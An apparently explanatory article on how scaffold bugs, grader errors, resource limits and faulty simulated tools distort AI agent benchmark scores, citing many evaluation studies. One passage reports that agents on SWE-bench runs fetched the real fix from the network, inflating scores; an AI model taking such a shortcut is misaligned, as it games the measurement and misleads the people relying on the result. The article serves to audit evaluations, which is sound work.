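# Scaffolding bugs and contradictory prompts in AI agent evaluations: how they distort success rates and how to find them

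## How a defect in the evaluation becomes part of the success rate

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to run commands, edit files or click through web pages. It reads the result of each call and then chooses the next step. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check at the end of each. The success rate, which appears on leaderboards and in model release notes, is the share of tasks (or attempts) that the evaluation records as passed.

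The success rate depends on the model and a good deal of other software, though people tend to read it as a property of the model alone. That other software has bugs. A defect is an error in the evaluation rather than an error by the agent. Silent defects are the awkward ones, because they raise no error message and leave a score that looks normal.

### One task from instruction to verdict

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line jobs, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Its *Tutorial* for task writers uses a deliberately easy example. The task instruction, the text the agent receives, asks for an SSH key pair (a private and a public file that let a user log in to another machine) at two named paths, without password protection.

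The environment is a container, an isolated Linux system built from a short recipe called a Dockerfile, which for this task installs the program that makes keys. The task's author also writes a reference solution, a single `ssh-keygen` command with an empty password, and a grader made up of two Python tests. One test checks that both files exist. The other checks that the private key's permissions are 600, so only its owner may read or change it, and that the public key's are 644, so everyone may read it.

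The evaluation harness is the code that sets up the task, starts the agent, applies limits and calls the grader. Harbor, one such harness, starts a container and gives the agent its instruction. Its documentation page *Task Structure* lists the settings a task author can choose, and the example there gives the agent 120 seconds, one processor and 2,048 MB of memory.

The scaffold, the code that turns a model into an agent, sits between the instruction and the model. It builds the prompts, passes on tool calls, manages the context (the text the model can see at each step) and determines when the run stops. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, Terminus 2, prompts the model to reply in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, the commands to run and a statement of whether the task is complete. The terminal is the only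 tool this task needs.

The harness copies the tests into the container only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot read them while it works. The harness then runs the tests, and the test script writes a 1 or a 0 to a file, which the harness reads as the task's result. The success rate is the average of these digits over all tasks.

Before trying a real model, the author runs an "oracle" agent that executes the reference solution. A pass shows only that the task has at least one solution that the grader accepts. The key-pair task passes this check despite two flaws. The grader would accept a password-protected key, although the instruction forbids one, and it would also accept two empty files with the right permissions. Either result would be a false pass, which is a pass verdict on a task that the agent did not complete. The instruction also doesn't mention permissions, so an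 agent that restricted the public key to its owner would fail even with a good key pair. That would be a false fail, which is a fail verdict on a task that the agent completed as instructed. According to a comment in the tutorial's code, a real task would need more tests.

Many papers call the scaffold a "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "agent harness" for everything around the model. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, found the word used both for whole products such as Claude Code and for the code that runs SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. *Harness Engineering*, by Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), makes the most useful distinction, between an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent, and an agent harness,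 which wraps a model. An auditor who reads of a "harness bug" needs to know which one the writer means, because a scaffold bug affects the agents built on that scaffold, while a bug in the evaluation harness can affect every agent on the benchmark.

### Two routes into the score

Some defects can change what the agent does, such as a tool that silently cuts off long files or a prompt contradiction (two demands the agent cannot both meet). The agent then really does fail, and the grader correctly records the failure. The success rate accurately measures how often the agent succeeds with the defect present.

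Other defects leave the agent alone and misread what it did. The tests for the key pair are of this kind.

The repair depends on which part was defective. If the grader was wrong, an auditor can often fix it and grade the saved result again, or judge the work from the transcript (the record of the run's messages, tool calls and outputs). If a broken tool led the agent to take the wrong steps, someone has to fix the tool and run the agent again, because there is no record of what the agent would have done with a working tool.

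Both routes can affect the same score. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", along with ambiguous instructions and tasks with random outcomes that no agent could reproduce exactly. After the fixes, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic gives only these two scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better grading and how much from the less restrictive scaffold.

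### The arithmetic of a wrong grader

For misreading there is an exact formula. Let p be the true rate, the share of attempts that the agent really completed. Let f be the false-fail rate, the share of completed attempts that the grader rejects, and g the false-pass rate, the share of uncompleted attempts that it accepts. Then:

observed rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

The relation comes from older work on imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes the matching correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and applies it to language models that act as graders. The same algebra applies to test scripts, so a script with the same error rates distorts the success rate by the same amount.

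Take p = 0.60, f = 0.10 and g = 0.02, and imagine 1,000 attempts:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Agent did not complete it | 8 | 392 | 400 |
| Total | 548 | 452 | 1,000 |

The benchmark reports 54.8% for an agent that deserves 60%.

The same formula can be rearranged as g + (1 − f − g)p, which is a straight line in p. The two kinds of error cancel when p = g/(f + g), so the measured rate equals the true rate there. The measured rate is too high when p is below this value and too low when p is above it. With the earlier numbers, the value is about 17%, and an agent with a true rate of 5% would score 6.4%. Lee and colleagues use an example with a much laxer grader (f = 0.10, g = 0.30), for which the value is 75%.

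The two kinds of grading error can cancel out, so an auditor can't take a plausible success rate as evidence that the grader works. If f = 0.10 and g = 0.15, with p still at 0.60, the observed rate is exactly 60%, even though the grader got 120 of the 1,000 verdicts wrong.

Comparisons between agents are less distorted, provided the grader has the same f and g for each agent. If a second agent has a true rate of 50%, its observed rate is 46.0%. The true gap of 10 points between the two agents shrinks to 8.8, because grading errors multiply every gap by 1 − f − g, here 0.88. The agents' ranking stays the same as long as f and g add up to less than 1.

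The ranking can change if the agents' error rates differ. If the second agent has a true success rate of 57%, three points below the first agent's, but a false-fail rate of only 0.02, its observed rate is 56.7%, almost two points above the first agent's.

Such differences do occur. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found several tasks in its own benchmark whose instructions gave a target score lower than the one the grader required. According to Anthropic, whose own models were among those disadvantaged, agents that followed the instruction failed and agents that ignored it did better. On those tasks, f was higher for the agent that followed instructions more closely.

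Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, looked for the same effect across a leaderboard. They took the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, and used the results of a stricter set of tests on the patches that had passed. The stricter tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passing patches, with a median of 17.7%, and the differences between agents were larger than chance would produce. Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of adjacent agents that had not been tied.

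Deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8 pairs. Neighbours on that leaderboard are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so their order was mostly noise even before the correction. The change in the leading group is a more reliable result. Before the correction, 23 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, and afterwards the leading group had five.

That 17.7% is a share of the passes, so it can't be used in the formula as g, which is a share of the uncompleted attempts. If an agent has an observed rate of 78% and no false fails, and 17.7% of its passes are wrong, its true rate is about 64% and g is about 0.39. Likewise, the 16 grader errors among 150 audited failures in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) give a share of failures, which can't be used as f because f is a share of completed attempts.

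If the values of f and g are trustworthy, the formula can be solved for p, giving p = (observed rate − g)/(1 − f − g). According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the result becomes unstable when 1 − f − g is small, and the same f and g can be used for several models only if the grader errs equally often on all of them. METR's tasks and the SWE-bench leaderboard both give reason to check whether it does before assuming so.

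### Tasks that no agent can pass

An average error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed across tasks. Sometimes they are concentrated in a few tasks that no agent can pass, because a file is missing or the grader checks for something that cannot occur. If a fraction u of the tasks is impossible to pass, the success rate cannot exceed 1 − u.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, had broken because live websites had changed since its release. Many of the graders depended on the old page structure. If none of the 13 can be passed, the highest possible score on the Chrome tasks is 33 out of 46, or 72%. An agent scoring 70% would then have passed nearly every working task, but a reader who saw only the score would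 think it had much more room to improve. Zhu and colleagues put the loss for the best open-source agent of the time at 28 points, about the most that 13 broken tasks out of 46 can cause.

The share of broken tasks in a benchmark does not always limit the score an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. Some of these tasks have tests that are too lax, which raises scores, so the estimate does not imply that 70% is the highest score an agent can honestly reach.

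A task with no passes is the obvious one to suspect. Anthropic holds that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is most often broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) says more cautiously that the cause may be a missing capability, missing context, the environment, the harness or the grader, and that the score alone is not enough to tell which. For a benchmark designed to be hard, the more cautious view is the better starting point, and a string of failures is a reason to inspect the task.

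### Why more runs do not help

An agent's success rate also varies by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models and two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each set-up ten times and collecting 60,000 transcripts. The success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the set-up. The variation remained even at a temperature of zero, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word.

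Repeating the evaluation is the right way to reduce this kind of error. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points for a single run becomes about 0.5 for the mean of ten. But the number of runs needed rises quickly as the improvement to be detected gets smaller. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36.

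A systematic defect affects every run, so averaging doesn't remove it. The agent in the earlier example has a true rate of 60% but an expected score of 54.8%. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, one run gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 points either side. Averaging ten runs narrows that to about 1 point, but the interval is still centred on 54.8%, so the wrong score looks more trustworthy.

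Intermittent defects also distort the success rate. If a grader crashes on one correct solution in ten, it has a 10% false-fail rate, and running more trials doesn't lower it. Anthropic notes that when several trials fail because the same container ran short of memory, they are not independent. The usual error bars assume independence, so they are too narrow.

### Task validity and outcome validity

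Zhu and colleagues turned these problems into an audit tool, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which rests on two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity means that an agent marked as passing has actually succeeded.

Violating either requirement can make a capable agent fail or an incapable one pass. Task validity is violated in the first way by an impossible task and in the second by a shortcut. On the airline tasks of tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. If the Dockerfile for the key-pair task had left a finished key pair in the right folder, an agent that did nothing would have passed that task too, and no improvement to the tests on the final files would have caught the problem. The current tests violate outcome validity in both ways,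 by accepting empty files and by requiring permissions that nobody asked for.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* offers a usable rule for graders: test exactly what the task statement declares. METR's threshold tasks broke this rule because the grader required a higher score than the instruction named. The task author could have raised the score in the instruction or lowered the one in the grader, and only someone who knew what the task was meant to measure could say which to change.

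Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. They chose the ten largely for their popularity, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common these violations are in benchmarks generally, but they do show that a benchmark's popularity is a poor reason to skip the audit.

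## Check the scaffold and the run settings

An audit can start with the scaffold, because a single bug there can affect every task. To find such a bug, an auditor needs the exact requests the scaffold sent to the model, the model's raw replies and the reason each attempt ended, not just a tidied transcript and a score.

### What the model receives and what the scaffold reads back

Before each model call, the scaffold assembles a prompt from the task instruction, its own standing instructions and the tool definitions. Parts of these can be lost. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes an example from a test of six models on mostly multiple-choice safety questions. One scaffold split each question into pieces for separate model calls, and safety scores fell by 7.3 points. The separate calls contained the question, but only 0 to 4% of them contained the answer options.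 A version that kept the options recovered 40 to 89% of the loss.

The replies in such a case can look sensible because the model answers the question it was given. The evidence is in the requests, and a simple way to check them is to add a unique string to the end of one task instruction and search for it in every request, including those to sub-agents.

Tool definitions need the same check. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested successive releases of the coding tool Qwen Code and had to exclude one because a bug severely restricted the available tools. If a bug like this drops tools from the request, comparing the tool list in the first request with the scaffold's documentation will expose it. If the tools are listed but don't work, one trial call to each will show it.

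The scaffold then has to find the tool call in the model's reply. Of the five scaffolds in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), four pass a structured call to a tool, while mini-SWE-agent runs the block of shell commands in the model's text. When parsing fails, the log shows a reply that clearly contains a command, followed by no execution or by a format error. An auditor can test the parser alone by running it on a dozen saved replies, including some with two commands or nested quotation marks, and comparing the output with what a person would extract.

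The documented cases concern final answers, which scaffolds and graders often extract with the same kind of code. In the safety study, a faulty search pattern in the answer extractor produced a 48-point gap on one benchmark. The scores looked normal, but reading the raw replies next to them exposed the fault. According to the same essay, government testing bodies from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran one maths benchmark on one model in late 2024 and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to output parsing and token limits (tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes).

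### Cut-off replies and lost context

A model's reply stops when it reaches the output cap, sometimes in the middle of a tool call. The log then shows a stop reason such as "length", or several replies with exactly the maximum number of tokens.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on about 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 52 Claude Code attempts, replies hit the scaffold's cap on reply length, and the scaffold prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't do this, and 34 of its attempts ended at the cap, of which 33 failed. Those 33 failures are 7.4% of the tasks, so truncation could account for at most 7.4 points of the deficit.

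Liu and Han then took the 73 tasks on which any OpenCode attempt had ended at the cap and ran each task twice under each of two caps. The larger cap raised the passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076), which suggests that truncation caused some of the failures but doesn't establish it. Rerunning only the affected tasks with a higher limit takes little compute, and it works as a test for most of the limits in this section.

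A long attempt can also outgrow the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. When that happens, mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt. On the 45 hardest tasks, Qwen3.8-27B lost 11 attempts this way in one run with mini-SWE-agent, but at most one with Claude Code or OpenCode, which condense the older conversation. Most of the 11 were on tasks that the model also failed with the other two scaffolds, so counting overflows overstates their effect on the success rate.

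A sudden drop in request size is a sign that the scaffold has condensed the conversation. If the agent then repeats earlier searches, it has probably lost information it needed. Rerunning the same tasks with a larger context window shows whether the loss affects the results.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, did this with two configurations of one scaffold. The control kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The treatment shortened old tool results, stepped in when the agent repeated itself and guarded against some predictable command errors. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

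| Context window (tokens) | Solved by control | Solved by treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the tightest window, the same package also helped three other models. The experiment can't show which parts of the package caused the improvement, and each configuration had only one attempt per task. The treatment used about twice as many model turns in the tight window, largely because the control had already stopped. Still, the scaffold lost 29 tasks in a small window and none in a large one, which is a good reason to record the window size with the score.

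### Stopping rules, time limits and network access

A run ends when the model declares the task finished or when the scaffold reaches a limit. If many attempts end at the same number of turns, the turn limit has probably cut some of them short. Doubling the limit for those attempts shows how many would have passed with more turns.

Caps can also differ between the agents in a comparison. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) limited the scaffolds Goose and OpenHands-SDK to 40 turns, but OpenCode offered no such setting through the Harbor harness. Depending on the model, between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's attempts reached 40 turns or more. Vats and Golev report that most of these attempts were failing anyway, so the extra turns probably didn't help OpenCode much.

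Time limits need the same check. In Liu and Han's comparison on the 45 hardest tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode had 5,760 seconds per task and Claude Code had 36,000. Twelve OpenCode attempts timed out over two runs. With the longer limit, none timed out, but OpenCode passed 32 of 89 scored attempts instead of 31, so the unequal limit had made almost no difference.

How the harness handles the time limit also affects the success rate. *Harness or Model?* (2026) stops the agent after 1,200 seconds and grades whatever code change exists at that point. Its logs separate completed attempts from timeouts, agent errors and infrastructure faults, and any evaluation harness could record these categories. The harness must also stop the agent before grading begins. Liu and Han had to discard attempts in which the tests started while the agent was still working. A task with a command that sleeps past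 the limit is enough to check whether the harness records the timeout separately and stops the agent before grading.

Open network access can raise a score. SWE-bench tasks, for example, come from public repositories, so the real fix is online. In Liu and Han's early runs, 312 of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched it. Of the scored attempts that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of attempts that never used the network. The two groups may have faced different tasks, so the 25-point gap is only a rough measure of the advantage. Searching the tool calls for the original repository's address reveals attempts that fetched the fix.

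Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network completely. The block would have broken OpenCode's search tools, which download a program on first use, so they installed that program in advance. Each tool needs a new trial call after any change to the run settings.

### Memory limits and Anthropic's experiment

Container software takes two memory settings, the amount it reserves for a task and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company gave both settings the same value when it ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, so a momentary spike in memory use was enough to kill a container. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The company's scores also did not match the official leaderboard, whose provider allows momentary spikes.

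Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended resources (1x) to no limit at all. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, and Anthropic gives these figures for three of the six:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
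| 1x | 5.8% | baseline |
| 3x | 2.1% | no clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between 1x and 3x, the extra room prevented crashes but barely changed the success rate, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. An auditor who added the 5.8% crash rate back to the score would have overcorrected.

Above 3x, however, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes can explain less than half of that rise. Anthropic attributes the change to the agent now being able to use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites. On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing the usual Python data science packages and run out of memory before writing any code, while others do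 the mathematics with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another even when there is no bug.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. On Terminal-Bench, the effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models but varied in size. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

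Killed containers usually leave an out-of-memory message or exit code 137 in the log. Running a sample of tasks at 1x and 3x and counting the kills is a better test than running the reference solutions, which may need far less memory than the first approach an agent tries. Anthropic recommends setting the reserved amount and the kill limit separately, but close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. It found a 3x limit reasonable for Terminal-Bench 2.0. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the configurations are documented and matched.

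### Retries and provider errors

Retrying a task after a lost connection is harmless, but retrying after a wrong answer gives the agent a second chance and inflates the success rate. The sign is a task with more attempts in the log than results in the score. To test the retry rule, an auditor can break the connection on one task, submit a deliberately wrong answer on another, and check that only the broken connection triggers a retry.

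Liu and Han found eight tasks that each had two scored attempts in what should have been a single run. They kept the attempt that finished last, then checked that keeping the first would not have changed any of the counts.

Errors at the model's provider can do more harm, because an evaluation may record them as wrong answers. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) documents one such case. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that involve web browsing and reading files, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and action in a single loop. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a complete plan before executing it.

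During the study, Anthropic's web-fetching tool sometimes returned an error code that the published client library could not read, which made the request fail. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 82% of its attempts in one planning scaffold and 79% in the other. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed all of theirs.

On the harder questions, counting the attempts lost to the provider error as wrong halved the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds, from 28 points to 14. On the easier questions, where ReAct had been Opus's best scaffold, excluding those attempts reduced the gap from 13 points to 3.

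Excluding lost attempts assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, but attempts that fetch web pages may well be harder. Reporting the success rate with and without the lost attempts at least shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice. Starace reported both rates, and also reran failed requests but never wrong answers. However, the Anthropic account ran out of credit partway through, so some failed requests to Anthropic's models were never retried, while those to other providers' models were.

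A simple test is to replace the provider with a stub that returns an error to every request. If the evaluation records these attempts as ordinary failures, any outage will count against the model. Liu and Han sensibly exclude attempts lost to infrastructure faults from the denominator and keep those that reached a step, time, context or output limit.

### Bug or design choice?

To distinguish a scaffold bug from a design choice, an auditor can ask whether the scaffold's developer would call the behaviour a mistake after seeing the log. Dropping the answer options from a multiple-choice question is a bug, while mini-SWE-agent's single shell tool and lack of context management are design choices. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) identifies 12 dimensions on which coding scaffolds differ, and auditors can use them to describe such choices.

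OpenCode's handling of cut-off replies is harder to classify. Liu and Han count it as part of what the scaffold delivers, which is right if the evaluation is meant to help someone decide whether to use OpenCode with that model. If it is meant to measure what the model can do, the same 34 attempts distort the result. The auditor should classify the behaviour according to the evaluation's stated purpose and describe it in either case.

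The adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark, is also worth checking. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-bench* (2026), by Zheng, Han and colleagues, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Anyone who saw only the lower score could easily have blamed the scaffold's design.

### How much the choice of scaffold changes the score

Vats and Golev compared the scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench, using Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 with one attempt per task. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference came close to statistical significance (95% interval from 0 to 18 points). In four of the six combinations of model and scaffold, the paper's count of solved tasks differs from its reported success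 rate by one or two tasks, or 2 to 4 points.

The difference in token use was much larger. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although the two took similar numbers of turns. But Goose's totals come to only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a scaffold that resends the conversation with every call, so some of the difference may come from how Goose counts tokens. Vats and Golev also list token accounting among the likely causes.

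ReAct had a different set of tools from the two planning scaffolds, so Starace's 28-point gap combines the effect of the tools with that of the loop. It doesn't show that the loop alone has a much stronger effect on success. The gap also depended on the model, and was 6 points for GPT-5.5 on the same questions.

Neither comparison reports how much the scores would change if the same scaffold ran again. Liu and Han added that control. On their 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the verdict on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%. No scaffold led consistently across the seven models. OpenCode trailed with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks over two runs.

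Small task sets make such comparisons weak. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Vats and Golev used 50 tasks, so their 8-point gap doesn't establish a moderate scaffold effect, though one remains possible.

The scaffold's version matters as well as its name. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 releases of Qwen Code on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each, using the same locally hosted model throughout. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. In one update, the success rate stayed at 26% while token use rose by 52%. Every change in that update had passed the project's automated checks, which tested whether the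 code worked but did not measure how the agent behaved.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran each release twice, and the two runs gave different verdicts on 12.3% of tasks. They say the runs agreed closely, and so attribute the changes in success rate to real changes in the software. But with that much disagreement, 35 identical releases would typically show a spread of about 10 points between the best and the worst. Some of the 16-point range is probably real, but a drop of a few points after an update is weak evidence of a bug.

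Scaffold choice can also change which model ranks first. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules. One model ranked highest of four with a reviewer in the scaffold (93.6%) and lowest when it could reach the rules only through search (82.1%). The intervals of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact order is uncertain, but the result is still a good reason to try a second scaffold before publishing a ranking.

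### CORE-Bench, where two changes arrived together

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team behind the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Switching to Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. The new scaffold added 36 points and the grading corrections added 17, though the split might have been different if the grading had been corrected first.

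The split between scaffold and grading might differ if the grading were corrected first. The post gives no score for CORE-Agent under the corrected grading, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one whose data had disappeared from the web. Two failures remained at 95%, which implies about 44 tasks, so the eight regraded tasks account for about 18 percentage points. CORE-Agent would have scored about 43% if none of the eight corrections applied to it and 61% if all of them did. With correct grading, the new scaffold therefore added roughly 34 to 52 points, provided that the corrections affected no other tasks. The higher end is more plausible if weaker agents rarely got far enough to encounter the grading errors, which the team says often surface only with capable agents.

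Even the lower figure is a very large scaffold effect, but it doesn't show that CORE-Agent had a bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved with Claude Code, from 44% to 62%, while Claude Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse. The team suggests that newer Claude models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions limit stronger models, but it had tested neither explanation. Regrading CORE-Agent's saved answers under the corrected rules would show how much of the difference came from the scaffold and how much from grading, without another agent run.

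## Check that the tools do what they tell the agent

A trial call to each tool shows whether it responds, but not whether the response is accurate. In most benchmarks, the tools are simulations written by the developers, and the agent can learn about them only from their descriptions and replies. If a tool reports a change it never made, the agent plans its next step using false information, and nothing in the log looks wrong.

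An executable-contract audit published in September 2026 checked whether 34 tools that change stored data, or claim to, do what they tell the agent. The tools came from four benchmarks: MedAgentBench, where agents work with patient records; tau2-bench, which covers customer service, as its predecessor tau-bench did; AgentDojo, which tests whether malicious text can hijack an agent; and MM-ToolSandbox, which tests tool use with images as well as text. The researchers confirmed seven tool defects and one grader flaw, each at a pinned commit (a fixed version of the code that anyone can look up).

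### From a description to a test

The researchers start with the text an agent can read about a tool, including its description and its success message, and turn each claim into a condition that a program can check. For example, tau2-bench has a tool called `refuel_data` that adds mobile data to a customer's phone line, and its description says that the line must be active. The program can therefore check that the call adds the data when the line is active, and that it returns an error and changes nothing when the line is inactive.

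A checking program then sets up a fresh environment, records its state, calls the tool and compares the states before and after the call. To test the second condition, it has to suspend a line and then try to add data to it. The program marks each condition as met, violated or untestable.

The audit looks for six classes of defect:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports a change it did not make | MedAgentBench reports success for a medical order and stores nothing |
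| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts in a situation that its description rules out | Tau2-bench adds data to a suspended phone line |
| Partial effect | The tool makes only some of the promised changes | Tau2-bench cancels a flight booking but does not free the seats |
| Ignored argument | The tool accepts a setting and does not use it | AgentDojo's car rental tool does not store the end time |
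| Invariant break | A call breaks a condition that should always hold | None confirmed |
| Reset leak | Data from one task survives into another | None confirmed |

Some other defects are easy to miss in a quick test. AgentDojo's banking tool can make a scheduled payment recurring but cannot turn that setting off, because the code applies the new value only when it is true. The tool reports a successful update either way. AgentDojo's Slack invitation tool is described as sending the invitation to a given email address, but its code never reads the address. In MM-ToolSandbox, a payment tool's description mentions a sorting option twice, but the code never passes the option on.

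The last step is to find out which scores a defect could affect, which a script can do without a language model. The script identifies the stored data that the tool failed to change or wrongly changed, searches the graders' code for places that read that data, and lists the tasks those graders score.

### MedAgentBench, where the success message is the evidence

Half of the 300 tasks in MedAgentBench call for information, and the other half may require an action such as ordering a test. The agent sends its requests in FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, using GET to read a record and POST to create one.

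The harness forwards only GET requests to the record server. When the agent sends a POST request, the harness checks that the content is valid JSON and replies that the request was accepted and executed successfully. The grader searches the transcript for POST requests and counts only those that received this reply. It therefore treats the harness's message as evidence that the action took place.

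The developers chose this design deliberately and described it in their paper. The record server takes about 90 seconds to start, and a server that never changes doesn't need a reset between tasks. But the agent sees only the success message.

None of the graders for the 150 action tasks checks for the new record. For 60 of these tasks, the grader uses only the transcript. For the other 90, it also checks the live records, but it still judges the order from the transcript. The developers' paper reports action success rates between 0% and 71.33% for 12 models. Those rates measure how often a model wrote the expected request, which is reasonable to measure but doesn't show that the order was placed. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) uses the same benchmark and accurately describes the results as proposed orders, not completed ones.

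The best evidence on whether the design makes the success rate too high or too low comes from *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The study shares two authors with the audit, so it is not independent confirmation. It ran two small models on 50 tasks, five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs. The agents sent 189 requests for tests or referrals, but the server held none of them afterwards.

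Bellibatlu and colleagues also sent one such order straight to the record server at two addresses. The server created the order at the correct address but returned an error at the more general one, although the benchmark reports success for both. Agents do send orders to the wrong address. Qwen3-4B placed orders on 20 of the 50 tasks at the higher temperature, and on 8 of those 20 its identical runs sent orders to different addresses.

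None of the 251 passing runs had used an address that the server would refuse, so the missing check produced no false passes of this kind. The study did not test whether the server would have refused any of those requests for other reasons. The design probably lowers the scores, because a real server's error message would have given the agent a chance to correct the address, whereas in the benchmark the agent reads that the order went through and moves on. Measuring how many agents would recover requires new runs with a server that returns these errors.

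The false message could also penalise careful agents. An agent that looks up its order after placing it will find nothing, and may use some of its eight allowed turns to place it again.

Other clinical benchmarks avoid the problem. The code graders in *PhysicianBench* (2026) query the record server for entries the agent created during the run, and check details such as the drug and the dose. According to *MedHarnessBench* (2026), which includes those tasks, the server is reset to its original state before each task. *MedHarnessBench* also records proposed actions, executed effects and the grader's judgments separately, which would let an auditor see where they differ. A quick check for any benchmark with write actions is to search the grader's code for a step that reads the stored data after the agent has finished.

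MedAgentBench scores still appear in model comparisons. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.940 for a healthcare model and 0.937 for the strongest frontier model it was compared with, a difference of about one task if the evaluation used all 300. The evaluation used its own tool-calling set-up, so anyone comparing these scores with older ones needs to know whether that set-up carries out writes. An earlier version of the model rose from 0.847 to 0.973 with changes that included a repair to the evaluation's configuration and prompt, so the rise can't be credited entirely to the model.

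### Exposure, reach and verdict change in tau2-bench

tau2-bench's code includes the check that `refuel_data` needs, but the developers commented it out. An agent can therefore add data to a suspended line, and the customer pays for it.

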